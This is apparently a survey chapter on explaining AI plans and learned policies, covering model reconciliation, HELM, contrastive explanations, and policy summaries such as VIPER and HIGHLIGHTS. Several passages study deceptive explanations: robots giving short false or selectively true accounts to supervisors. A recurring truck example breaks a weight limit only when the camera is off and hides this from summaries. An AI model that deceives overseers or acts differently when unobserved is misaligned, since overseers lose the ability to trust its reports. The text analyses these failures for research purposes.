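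Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly have caused it, without observing what did. Another of their experiments supports this better than the stocking experiment does. They asked 152 students to read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Since both groups made the same mistake, they were probably relying on the same general idea of what moves readers.

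The claim about the crib passage is false, because removing the passage changed nothing. The shoppers' explanations left out the position of the stockings, even though moving a pair from right to left would have made people less likely to choose it. It is harder to say whether the reasons they gave were also false. A shopper who said the chosen pair felt better made was wrong about the stockings, but may have been right that this impression led to the choice, and position could have produced the impression. The experiment also doesn't show which shoppers position affected, since some would have chosen the same pair wherever it was.

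Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that other factors may have mattered more to people's choices than the ones they studied, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study is not a fair test of introspection, and that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report comparing four pairs and choosing one, yet not know what influenced the choice.

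That may be a good defense of introspection, but the shoppers' explanations are still incomplete, because anyone predicting their choices would also need to know about position. A similar argument has arisen over language models that don't mention hints in their prompts.

### Why a coarser explanation can be better

Still, some philosophers argue that a coarser explanation can be better than a detailed one, even for a reader with unlimited time. Their argument has four premises.

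1. To explain an outcome is to show what it depended on, meaning what would have had to be different for the outcome to be different.
2. If changing a detail would have left the outcome the same, the outcome did not depend on that detail.
3. Including such a detail either suggests a dependence that doesn't exist or adds nothing to the explanation.
4. Leaving it out lets the explanation cover other cases in which the same outcome would have occurred.

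The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. The explanation "because the target was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too. "Because the target was red" includes just enough detail to account for the peck. Philosophers call this match between cause and effect proportionality.

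Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), turns the idea into a procedure. The explainer starts with a detailed causal account that guarantees the outcome, then removes details or makes them less precise for as long as the account still guarantees it. Suppose the truck took the long road with 14.3 tonnes of steel on board and the camera on. The explainer can drop "steel" and change "14.3 tonnes" to "over the limit", but has to keep the camera, because without it the account no longer guarantees that the truck takes the long road.

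It is hard to state a rule that always picks "red" over "scarlet". Woodward proposed in 2010 that a proportional explanation should give accurate information about when the different outcomes would occur, and nothing else. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that a very specific explanation can meet this standard. "The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet and not cyan" is true, and each of its two possible causes matches one of its two possible effects. "The truck took the long road because it was carrying 14.3 tonnes of steel and not two tonnes of bread" meets the standard in the same way, so the rule gives no reason to prefer "over the limit".

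Requiring the explanation to cover every possibility rules out "scarlet and not cyan", which gives no information about crimson or green, but Franklin-Hall argues that this repair goes too far. The pigeon might also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. The explanation would then have to be that the target was red, or someone fed the pigeon, or tickled it, and so on. That list is nearly useless as an account of why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

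Woodward accepts the first objection and has revised the rule. Under the revised version, the better of two true explanations of the same outcome is the one that more fully shows what the outcome depends on. "Red" is then a better explanation than "scarlet and not cyan". However, a long table of the pigeon's response to every shade is just as good as "red", because it shows the same dependence. Woodward concludes that proportionality permits coarse explanations without requiring them. This is weaker than the claim that coarser is better, but it is enough to rebut the view that leaving out detail always makes an explanation worse.

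Blanchard has a good answer to the objection about the list. "Red" is clearly better than "scarlet and not cyan" because it contains all the same information and more. The list isn't better than "red" in this way, because it adds some information about what makes pigeons peck but loses some about this particular peck. Someone told that the target was red learns that a different color would have prevented the peck, but someone given the list can't conclude this, because for all they know the pigeon pecked because it was tickled.

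Franklin-Hall agrees that explanations with little detail can be at least as good as detailed ones, and disputes only whether proportionality shows this. *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* presents Franklin-Hall's alternative of looking for the causes that take the least detail to state and do the most to make the outcome stable.

Everyday explanations often leave out more detail than proportionality allows. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that people accept compressed descriptions that lose relevant information, although Woodward's account implies that they shouldn't. People may be making a mistake, or they may be giving up some accuracy for another benefit, such as a description they can remember. In either case, the argument about the pigeon doesn't support the practice, because the detail omitted there, the shade of red, makes no difference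 to the peck.

### Which details can go

The argument justifies leaving out details that make no difference to the contrast someone is asking about. If someone asks why the truck took a light load over the bridge rather than by the long road, "the load was light" is enough, and the explanation can omit the camera. If they ask why a heavy load took the long road, the explanation can omit the exact weight but not the camera. A dispatcher might be satisfied with "heavy load" in both cases, but that would only show that the explanation is plausible.

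A detail that is irrelevant to one question can therefore be essential to another. Woodward's revised rule applies only after someone has chosen which outcome to explain, and Woodward accepts that this choice depends on the investigator's interests. For example, the "on record" model suits a question about the route but not one about damage to the bridge.

This is a serious limit when the person asking doesn't know what to ask. An overseer could ask about each of the 80 light trips and get answers that omit nothing relevant to those trips, but none would mention the camera. The overseer would learn about it only by asking about a heavy trip, or by asking how the truck chooses routes in general and getting a complete answer.

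EU law sets one standard for how much detail is enough. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The company must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data, so a merely plausible account is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority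 or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

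## Explaining a plan at the listener's level of detail

A planner works from an explicit model of the task, so a program can search that model for the details a particular listener is missing. The best-known method, model reconciliation, changes the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed this method and criticized earlier systems for explaining plans in a "soliloquy", using only the planner's own model.

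### Correcting the listener's model

Suppose a plan π is the cheapest one in the planner's model, but the listener's model seems to allow a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model, each of which has to agree with the planner's. If M̂ is the listener's model after the corrections, the explanation succeeds when

C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here C(π, M̂) is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation "complete", meaning that the listener can no longer think of a better plan. A complete explanation can still leave out most of what shaped the plan.

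Their example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm (which also lowers the torso), drives, and puts the block down. A listener who thinks the robot can drive in any posture will see tucking as a wasted step. One correction, "driving requires a tucked arm", is enough to make the plan optimal in that listener's model.

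That correction can stop working if the listener learns more. Someone who finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking lowers it, will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. A monotonic explanation is one that no further correction can undo. For Fetch, the smallest such explanation tells the listener both that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso.

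Suppose the delivery truck's dispatcher thinks an overweight bridge crossing costs nothing extra, and asks why the truck took a heavy load by the long road. The dispatcher is missing three facts: an overweight crossing incurs a fine, the fine applies only when the camera is on, and the camera is on. The first fact alone makes the long road the better choice, so the smallest explanation leaves out the camera. But a dispatcher who later learned that the fine depends on the camera, and assumed it was off, would expect the truck to use the bridge. A monotonic explanation therefore has to include the fact that the camera is on.

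Chakraborti and colleagues tested their search on standard planning problems, deleting random parts of the model to represent what the listener didn't know. In four block-stacking problems with 10 differences between the models, the smallest explanations had two or three corrections and the smallest monotonic ones had three to five. On one problem, increasing the number of differences from 3 to 10 raised the search time from 18 seconds to nearly two hours.

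The method also assumes that the system has a copy of the listener's model and that the listener can plan as well as the planner. Neither assumption is likely to hold when the listener is a dispatcher.

### A lattice of simpler models

In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) assume that the listener's model is the planner's model with some facts missing. Their method, Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling (HELM), therefore doesn't need a copy of the listener's model. They developed it further in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (2021).

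In HELM, a model describes the task in facts that can be true or false, and an action's preconditions are the facts that must be true before the agent can take it. Projecting out a fact means deleting it everywhere it appears. For example, a rover can sample a rock only if it is at the rock, has an empty store and has more than 75 percent battery. With the battery fact projected out, it only needs to be at the rock with an empty store.

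Deleting a precondition never makes an action harder to take, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simpler one. The simpler model also allows some plans that wouldn't work in reality. A listener who is missing facts is therefore too optimistic and may suggest a plan that can't succeed.

Projecting out one fact at a time produces a lattice of models, with the full model at the bottom and one fewer fact at each level up. Five facts give up to 2⁵ = 32 models. The search has four steps.

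1. The listener asks why the agent didn't follow some other plan, which is the foil.
2. The listener must think the foil would work, so the system discards every model in which it fails.
3. Among the models that remain, the system picks out the simplest.
4. It looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the foil fail when added to those models.

The system doesn't have to work out which of the remaining models is the listener's. Adding facts to a model can only rule out plans, so facts that rule out the foil in the simplest models also rule it out in the more detailed ones.

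In the main example, a rover on Mars plans to drive to its lander, recharge there, drive to a rock and take a sample. Someone at mission control asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The designers think this person may not know about five things: whether the battery is above 25, 50 or 75 percent, whether the store is full, and whether the solar panels are active. Explaining the 75 percent threshold is enough to answer the question. Sampling needs a battery above 75 percent, the battery starts below that, and recharging at the lander raises it past that level. Once the listener knows this, they can see that the direct plan would fail at the sampling step, so the system can leave out the other four facts.

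An engineer who already knows about the battery might suggest driving straight to the rock and charging from the solar panels there. The system should then give a different answer, that the panels have to be active and aren't. The alternative a listener suggests, called the foil, thus lets the system estimate roughly how much the listener knows. Designers can also rank the facts so that the system tries task rules anyone can follow before details such as where a robot can grip an object.

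When no plan exists, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, find the simplest model in which the task is still impossible, then go one step up the lattice to a model in which it is possible. They list the subgoals that every plan in that model has to reach and report the first one that the agent can't reach in the model below. For instance, a user who asks for one taxi for four people might learn that the taxi can't take a third passenger because new city rules allow only two.

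### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

A single foil is easy to defeat because the system can try the facts one by one. In these models a plan fails as soon as one precondition fails, so if a set of facts defeats the foil, some fact in the set defeats it alone.

When there are several foils, each fact may defeat only some of them, and the system needs the fewest facts that together defeat them all. This is the set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be rewritten as an explanation problem, with each item becoming a foil and each set becoming a fact that defeats the foils for its items. A quick way to find the smallest explanation would therefore also solve any set cover problem quickly. Set cover is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems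 whose proposed answers are quick to check, so finding the smallest explanation is NP-complete too.

A greedy search is faster. At each step, it adds the fact that defeats the most remaining foils for its cost. Suppose there are six foils and every fact has a cost of 1. Fact A defeats foils 1, 2 and 3, fact B defeats 4, 5 and 6, and fact C defeats 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy search starts with C and then needs both A and B to defeat foils 3 and 6, so it gives three facts when A and B would be enough. The 2021 paper bounds the cost of the greedy answer at ln k times the minimum cost, where k is the most foils that one fact can defeat. This bound is slightly too low, since it would allow only 2 × ln 4 ≈ 2.8 facts in this example. The standard bound for set cover is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum cost. On satellite problems with four foils, the greedy search took about 68 percent less time,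 and its explanations cost only about 1.4 percent more.

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people find explanations with fewer facts easier to use. They asked 28 students to play a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, in which the player first had to turn on a switch. The students knew which actions were available but not what each action did or required. Whenever a student tried an impossible action, the game explained why it was impossible. The explanations used the full model for half the students and a version with most facts removed for the other half.

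The group with simpler explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1). Mental demand differed most (1.4 against 2.9). With 14 people in each group, this is modest evidence that simpler explanations help people finish a task. The experiment didn't measure how well the students understood the game afterward. It also didn't test the search for the smallest explanation, because the game picked one of the failed preconditions at random.

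### What HELM guarantees

HELM guarantees that the foil fails in both the listener's corrected model and the planner's full model, and that no fact the listener learns later can make it work again. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the foil.

The explanation may cite a fact that the planner's search never weighed. The rover's planner may never have considered going straight to the rock, or may have rejected the idea for another reason. Facts that the explanation leaves out may also have played a part. If the rover's store had also been full, either that or the low battery would have ruled out the direct route, and the system would have given whichever reason took less explaining. A listener who heard only about the battery might wrongly conclude that a charged rover could have gone straight there.

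A foil may also be possible but have a high cost, like taking an overweight truck across the bridge. Sreedharan and colleagues handle these foils by comparing costs, and when a simpler model merges several situations, it uses the lowest of their costs. If the truck's cost is 1 minus its reward, a heavy load costs 0.35 by the long road, 0.85 over the bridge with the camera on, and 0.05 over the bridge with the camera off. If the dispatcher knows only that the load is heavy, the model gives the bridge a cost of 0.05, so the bridge still looks better than the long road. Saying only that the camera is on isn't enough either, because the load might be light. The system has to give both facts, which rules out the truck's original explanation.

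This works only if the designers list the camera as a fact the listener might not know. If they don't, the method treats the dispatcher as already knowing about the camera and leaves it out of the explanation.

### Why one plan costs more than another

A system can work out how the alternative would have turned out, instead of asking what the listener doesn't know. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the question "Why A rather than B?" into a constraint that forces the planner to choose B. The planner solves the constrained problem, and the user can compare the two plans.

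*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out why the forced plan is worse. The system removes a detail from both problems, such as a precondition or the time an action takes, and solves them again. If the two new plans are equally good, that detail is a cause of the difference. For example, a user asks why the plan uses Truck 1 instead of Truck 2, and the plan forced to use Truck 2 takes longer. Removing a bridge's weight limit makes the two plans equal, so the limit is a cause.

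Two formulas score each removal, which they write as α:

Convergence = 1 − D(π_α, π^c_α) / D(π, π^c)

Perturbation = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

Here π is the original plan and π^c is the plan under the constraint. The subscript α marks the plans found after the removal. M is a plan's cost, and D is the difference in cost between two plans. Convergence is the share of the original difference that disappears, and perturbation is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan. Suppose the original plan costs 40 and the constrained plan costs 60.

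| Detail removed | Original problem | Constrained problem | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit | 40 | 40 | 1 − 0/20 = 1 | 0/40 = 0 |
| Loading times | 36 | 46 | 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 | 4/40 = 0.1 |
| Travel times | 5 | 5 | 1 − 0/20 = 1 | 35/40 = 0.875 |

Removing either the weight limit or the travel times closes the whole gap. But removing the travel times leaves hardly any delivery problem, so "because driving takes time" is a poor explanation. Krarup and colleagues consider removals with a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0 the most suitable for explanations.

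That preference can count against the correct explanation. Suppose the dispatcher asks why, with the camera on, the truck took a heavy load by the long road. The truck's plan cost 0.35, and forcing it over the bridge would have cost 0.85. Without the fine, the truck would choose the bridge without being forced, so both plans would cost 0.05. Convergence is 1, but perturbation is 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.86, almost as high as for removing travel times. The fine is still the correct explanation. Perturbation will be above zero whenever the foil would have been the better plan without some obstacle, and people often ask about a foil for that reason.

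### How people explain the same differences

Krarup and colleagues then looked at whether people explain plans this way. They recruited 20 people online and gave each four tasks: deliveries, satellite photography, building houses and a planetary rover. Each task came with an optimal plan and two questions about why a constraint made the plan worse or the problem impossible. In the delivery task, meat spoils after 21 minutes in a truck without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck can drive to the grocer and then the butcher in 25 minutes, but an unrefrigerated one has to visit the butcher first, which makes the drive 35 minutes.

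The participants wrote 160 explanations. For each reason a participant gave, the researchers removed the matching detail from the planning problem and measured the effect.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| H1. Explanations correspond to removing details from the problem | 151 of 160 explanations (94%) | Yes |
| H2. Each removal closes the whole gap | 159 of 265 removals (60%) | Yes |
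| H3. Those that do leave the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 of 159 (80%) | Yes |
| H4. Each explanation uses only one removal | 71 of 151 (47%) | No |
| H5. The content comes from the task, question and plans, or from reasoning about them | 88% of the text | Yes |
| H6. Explanations give causes and don't just describe differences | 123 of 160 (77%) | Yes |

H1 is the least surprising result, because almost any reason that refers to a feature of the task has a matching detail to remove, so nearly every explanation would count. The statistical tests also treat the explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight of them. H3 is more informative, because it suggests that people usually choose causes that leave the rest of the problem intact.

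The researchers recommend that automatic explanations be minimal, but the failure of H4 doesn't support this. Of the explanations that used removals, more than half used at least two.

People were also often wrong. Of the 265 removals, 58 closed only part of the gap and 48 did nothing. Many of those 48 came from a satellite question in which participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. This didn't cause the delay, because the satellite could do it while doing other things. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, these participants gave a plausible but wrong cause, even though they had the whole problem in front of them. A system that copied human explanations too closely might copy such mistakes.

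### When the listener can't follow the inference

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, call this an inferential gap. They represent a reasoner's ability as the time the reasoner needs to check a claim in a given model, which is infinite if the reasoner can't check it. A gap exists when the person and the system need different amounts of time.

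The framework first turns the user's question into a claim about the best any plan could do, such as "no plan has any chance of reaching the goal". It then simplifies the model until a person can check the claim, and adds a demonstration, usually an example of a plan being carried out.

In their example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake, and the user asks why. The full answer involves the robot's movements and the chance that it will drop something. But even if the system ignores both and looks only at making the batter, the task is still impossible, because mixing requires a whisk and the robot doesn't have one. So the robot explains the mixing step and walks the user through an attempt that fails there.

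To keep simplification from misleading people, Sreedharan and colleagues require it to be sound, meaning that any claim of this kind that holds in the simplified model must also hold in the original. Dropping the movement constraints is sound, since a task that is impossible without them is still impossible with them. They also want the system to tell users that the model is simplified. They recognize that without some such limit, a system's explanation could be a lie, based on a model so simple that it had nothing to do with the real problem.

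Soundness ensures only that the robot can't bake the cake. Buying a whisk might not solve the problem, because the robot's arm might also be unable to reach the oven.

Nobody can yet accurately measure how long a person would take to check a claim, so the researchers use substitutes, such as how long a computer takes or how long the model's description is, along with a ranking of simplifications based on a study of users. The system can therefore find the model that is simplest by these measures, but a particular listener may find a different model easier.

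### When an explanation becomes a lie

Model reconciliation requires every correction to agree with the planner's model. Without that rule, the same search will find false explanations that satisfy the listener just as well. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, distinguish lies of omission, in which the agent denies something that is in its model, from lies of commission, in which it makes up something that isn't. Their "omission" is narrower than the everyday meaning, because the agent has to say something false and not merely keep quiet.

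They illustrate this with a robot searching a damaged building. Its supervisor, who has only the original floor plan, asks for a photo of the swimming pool and wonders why the robot is taking such a long route. The honest explanation is that rubble blocks the way in two places. Saying "There is no door between here and the pool" would be a lie of omission, and saying "Rubble is blocking the door" would be a lie of commission. Each lie requires one correction to the supervisor's model and the truth requires two, so a system that looks only for the shortest explanation would choose a lie.

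Lies of commission are harder to compute because the search no longer has a true model as its target. If the two models have 30 parts each and differ in 10, a search limited to true explanations has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models to consider. A search that also allows invention within those parts could have up to 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion.

The robot can also mislead its supervisor without explaining anything. If it climbs over the rubble as the supervisor expects, the supervisor has no reason to ask questions and never learns about the damage. The robot could even have a different goal, as long as the expected route serves that goal too.

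Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that an agent deceives in these ways only if someone programs it to, with one exception. An agent that looks for the shortest explanation will leave out details it used in its decision and leave the listener's known misconceptions uncorrected, provided the plan still looks best. In their example, the robot mentions the two piles of rubble but not a collapsed wall that seems to open a shorter route. The supervisor learns that this route is also blocked only after noticing the wall and asking again. Everything the robot said was true, but the supervisor could have made other decisions in the meantime using the wrong map. A monotonic explanation would have prevented the second question, though it can also leave errors uncorrected if they don't affect this plan.

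An earlier paper by the same researchers, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), surveyed people about such behavior in a search-and-rescue team. Three groups of about 50 people considered a human misleading a human, a robot misleading a human, and a human misleading a robot. They were divided on lying to improve the team's work. About 60 percent approved of a short false explanation when the listener was a robot.

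The survey also asked about a true explanation that was coarser than the actual reasoning. To justify a roundabout route, a team member says that the left and right parts of the building aren't connected in the upper half of the map, though the team member didn't think in those terms when planning the route. When both team members were human, 15 percent of respondents objected and more than half approved. Approval was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human. The explanation seems reasonable for a teammate who needs to know which way to go, since it is true and saves time. An overseer who wants to know how the robot chose its route would need the actual reasoning.

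## Summarising what a learned policy does

An explanation of a plan can quote the planner's model, which contains statements such as "sampling needs a battery above 75 percent." A policy learned by reinforcement usually comes with no such statements. Training produces a network that turns a state into an action, and often a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect from each state. Neither contains the rule that an overweight crossing incurs a fine when the camera is on, even if the fine shaped both.

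Engineers can still run the policy and record what it does. Most methods for explaining a whole policy use these recordings to build something simpler, such as a graph, a decision tree, a few video clips or a paragraph of text.

### Abstract policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) turns a policy into a graph. Each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The method describes states by yes-or-no features, such as "the load is heavy".

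1. Take the recorded steps in which the agent acted as its current policy would, and group them by action.
2. In each group, score how much each feature affects the value of the states.
3. Split the group that has the highest score, using the feature that produced it. Repeat until no score is above a threshold, ε.
4. For each group, count how often its steps lead to each of the other groups.

The score of a feature is the size of

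(q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are those states' shares of the group.

The explanation comes from the features used to split the states into groups. In one test, an agent had to make an item from parts. One group contained every state in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and in those states it always made item 1, which requires both. The explanation for that action is "It made item 1 because it had items 2 and 3." The arrows show what usually comes next.

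Topin and Veloso tested the method on randomly generated tasks of this kind. With 15 items and recordings that covered a tenth of the possible states, the graphs were more than 93 percent accurate in showing whether a feature mattered. With 80 percent of the states, they were 98.7 percent accurate. The graphs also stayed small as the tasks grew to about a billion states. However, the policies came from an exact calculation rather than a neural network, and Topin and Veloso had not yet finished a study with users.

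The delivery truck shows what can happen to a rare state. Suppose the recording is the truck's 100 trips, and the value of a state is the reward for that trip. Grouping by action gives 82 bridge trips and 18 long-road trips. The bridge group includes the two overweight crossings, which earn 0.95 where a light load earns 1. The score for load in that group is

(1 − 0.95) × √(80/82 × 2/82) ≈ 0.05 × 0.154 ≈ 0.008

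Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest gap in value between the best action and the second best, which is 0.3 for the truck. The group therefore stays whole, and the overweight crossings are not distinguished from the lawful ones. The group is more likely to stay whole when heavy loads are rare. If they made up half the group, a difference in value of more than 0.6 between them and the rest would split it. With two heavy loads in 82, the difference would have to exceed 1.9, which is more than the truck can earn on a trip.

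Grouping by load wouldn't solve the problem. For policies that involve chance, Topin and Veloso suggest averaging the actions in a group. For heavy loads, this would give "long road 90 percent, bridge 10 percent." The truck would seem to choose at random, although what the camera shows determines every choice.

### Trees, clips and causal chains

Other summaries lose different things.

| Summary | What it keeps | What it drops |
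|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A rule that covers every state | Distinctions that matter little to the tree's training score |
| Selected clips | What the agent did at a few moments | The rule behind it, and all the other moments |
| Causal chain | A reason for one action, and a later action it makes possible | Factors missing from the designer's causal graph |

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for fitting a decision tree to a neural network. VIPER records the network's choices as it plays and trains a tree to copy them. The tree then plays, and VIPER adds the states it reaches to the data, along with what the network would have done in each. It then trains a new tree on the expanded data. VIPER also gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose more reward.

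Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why the weighting matters. The expert walks left along a corridor and turns off at one place to collect a prize. One imitator walks left and agrees with the expert at every step except the turn, so it earns nothing. Counting agreements would still favor it over a second imitator that walks right, disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, and finds a prize nearly as big.

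On the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967. The researchers reported the score but not how often the tree chose the same action as the network, so the result shows that the tree plays as well as the network but not that it plays the same way.

In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in trials, but a verification program found that the paddle could waver and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that it never loses. The proof is useful if the tree replaces the network, as they intend, but less useful to someone who keeps the network and treats the tree as an explanation. The unrepaired tree would have led that person to expect a fault the network didn't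 have, and a tree could just as easily fail to show a real one.

Big trees are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees unaided. Smaller trees are easier to follow, but *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that can't approximate the network well also performs badly.

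Video clips avoid the need for a rule. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick the moments when the agent's choice matters most. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the agent's estimates for its best and worst actions. In their experiments, the program ran 50 simulated games and kept five short clips around the most important states.

For the truck, which always takes its best action, this gap is the same as VIPER's weight.

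| Load | Camera | Trips | Gap between best and worst action | Share of VIPER's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | On or off | 80 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 71.4% |
| Heavy | On | 18 | 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5 | 26.8% |
| Heavy | Off | 2 | 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.3 | 1.8% |

The weighting makes the overweight crossings count for slightly less than their 2 percent share of trips, because the truck's reward includes the fine but not the damage to the bridge. HIGHLIGHTS does worse, because if each clip shows one trip, all five will show the truck taking the long road when its load is heavy and the camera is working. A viewer would conclude that the truck respects the weight limit.

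Amir and Amir found that their method, HIGHLIGHTS, helped people compare agents. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time, showed people clips of two agents at once, and paid a bonus for choosing the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds compared with random clips were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with a version that avoids similar clips.

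In the first experiment, participants were no more confident on the one pair where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it left out. They also warn that a badly trained agent may misjudge which states are important, so the clips may be least informative for the agents that most need checking. ASQ-IT, a tool tested in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), lets users query an agent's behavior and watch the matching clips. This would suit a dispatcher who already suspected the camera.

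Viewers of clips have to work out the reasons for an agent's actions themselves. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tries to supply those reasons. The researchers first collected 240 explanations of agents' behavior from 30 people and found that people often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. For example, an agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers.

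One method combines a small decision tree fitted to the policy, a causal graph of how actions affect the task, and a neural network that predicts the later action. The explanation includes only factors in the tree that also lie on the causal path from the action to the goal. In a scenario based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the explanation might be that the agent trained a marine because it had too few units, so that it could then attack and destroy more enemy units and buildings.

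Across six tasks, the tree predicted between 68 and 97 percent of the agent's actions. The researchers then tested the explanations on 90 people in three scenarios. In a cooperative building task, people given the new explanations answered correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those given a causal explanation without the later action and 46 percent for those given none. In the other two scenarios, the new explanations beat no explanation (60 against 38 percent, and 80 against 62), but their advantage over the simpler causal ones wasn't statistically significant. The cooperative task asked people what they would do next, while the other two asked what the agent would do. The largest gain is therefore evidence that the explanations help people do their part of the task, but only indirect evidence that people understood the agent.

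Saying that the agent trained marines "to make an attack possible" may also be too strong. These agents learn without a model of what their actions lead to, and a separate network predicts those outcomes. An attack may reliably follow the training of marines without being the agent's reason for training them. Using the causal graph can also remove real reasons from an explanation. If the truck's designer drew a graph that linked routes only to delivery times, the method would leave out the camera even if the tree had found it.

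### When the user has no word for it

All these summaries except the clips need named features. The Pong network saw only images, but the tree that copied it used the ball's position and speed, which someone had chosen in advance. Features chosen this way may leave out a distinction that the network relies on.

Sreedharan and colleagues address this vocabulary mismatch in *Bridging the Gap*. To explain why an action would have failed in a given state, their system starts with the user's concepts that are absent from that state. It then removes any that are also absent from a sampled state where the action works. If none remain, it reports that the user's set of concepts is incomplete.

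The programs that detect each concept sometimes make mistakes, so the full version tracks a probability for each candidate instead of ruling it out after one contrary sample. A concept gains support when it is present in a state where the action works, but a common concept gains very little because it would probably have been there anyway. Suppose a concept starts at even odds and appears in all ten of ten successful samples. Ignoring detection errors, its probability rises above 99.9 percent if it is present in half of all states, but only to about 52.5 percent if it is present in 99 percent of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system found the right condition for all four questions the researchers tried, though with only 51 percent confidence for one very common condition.

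If the alternative would have worked but cost more, the system looks for concepts that guarantee the higher cost. Suppose a dispatcher whose only concepts are "light" and "heavy" asks why the truck didn't take the bridge when it had a heavy load and the camera on. As in HELM, "heavy" alone guarantees only that the bridge costs at least 0.05, which is less than the long road's 0.35, so the system would correctly report that the dispatcher's concepts are not enough to explain the choice.

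But it has to sample a heavy trip with the camera off. If it samples ten heavy trips at their usual frequency, there is a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent chance that the camera is on in all ten. It would then answer "because the load is heavy", and the dispatcher couldn't tell that anything was missing.

In one of the researchers' tests on graduate students, 19 out of 20 preferred an explanation that named the missing condition to a shorter one that only pointed out the failed action. In another, people played a version of Sokoban and received an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. The 23 who received explanations in words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw the relevant part of the screen highlighted. This is good evidence that named conditions help people learn the rules of a task, but the tests didn't measure whether people understand a policy.

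### Summaries written by language models

Language models can summarise a policy without a fixed list of concepts. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of an agent moving around a small grid, converted each observation and action into text, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to describe the agent's strategy. They did this for seven agents in five environments.

Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered about 81 percent of the students' points, with half credit for partial matches, and the students accepted about 82 percent of the model's points on the same scale. No student accepted the statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles."

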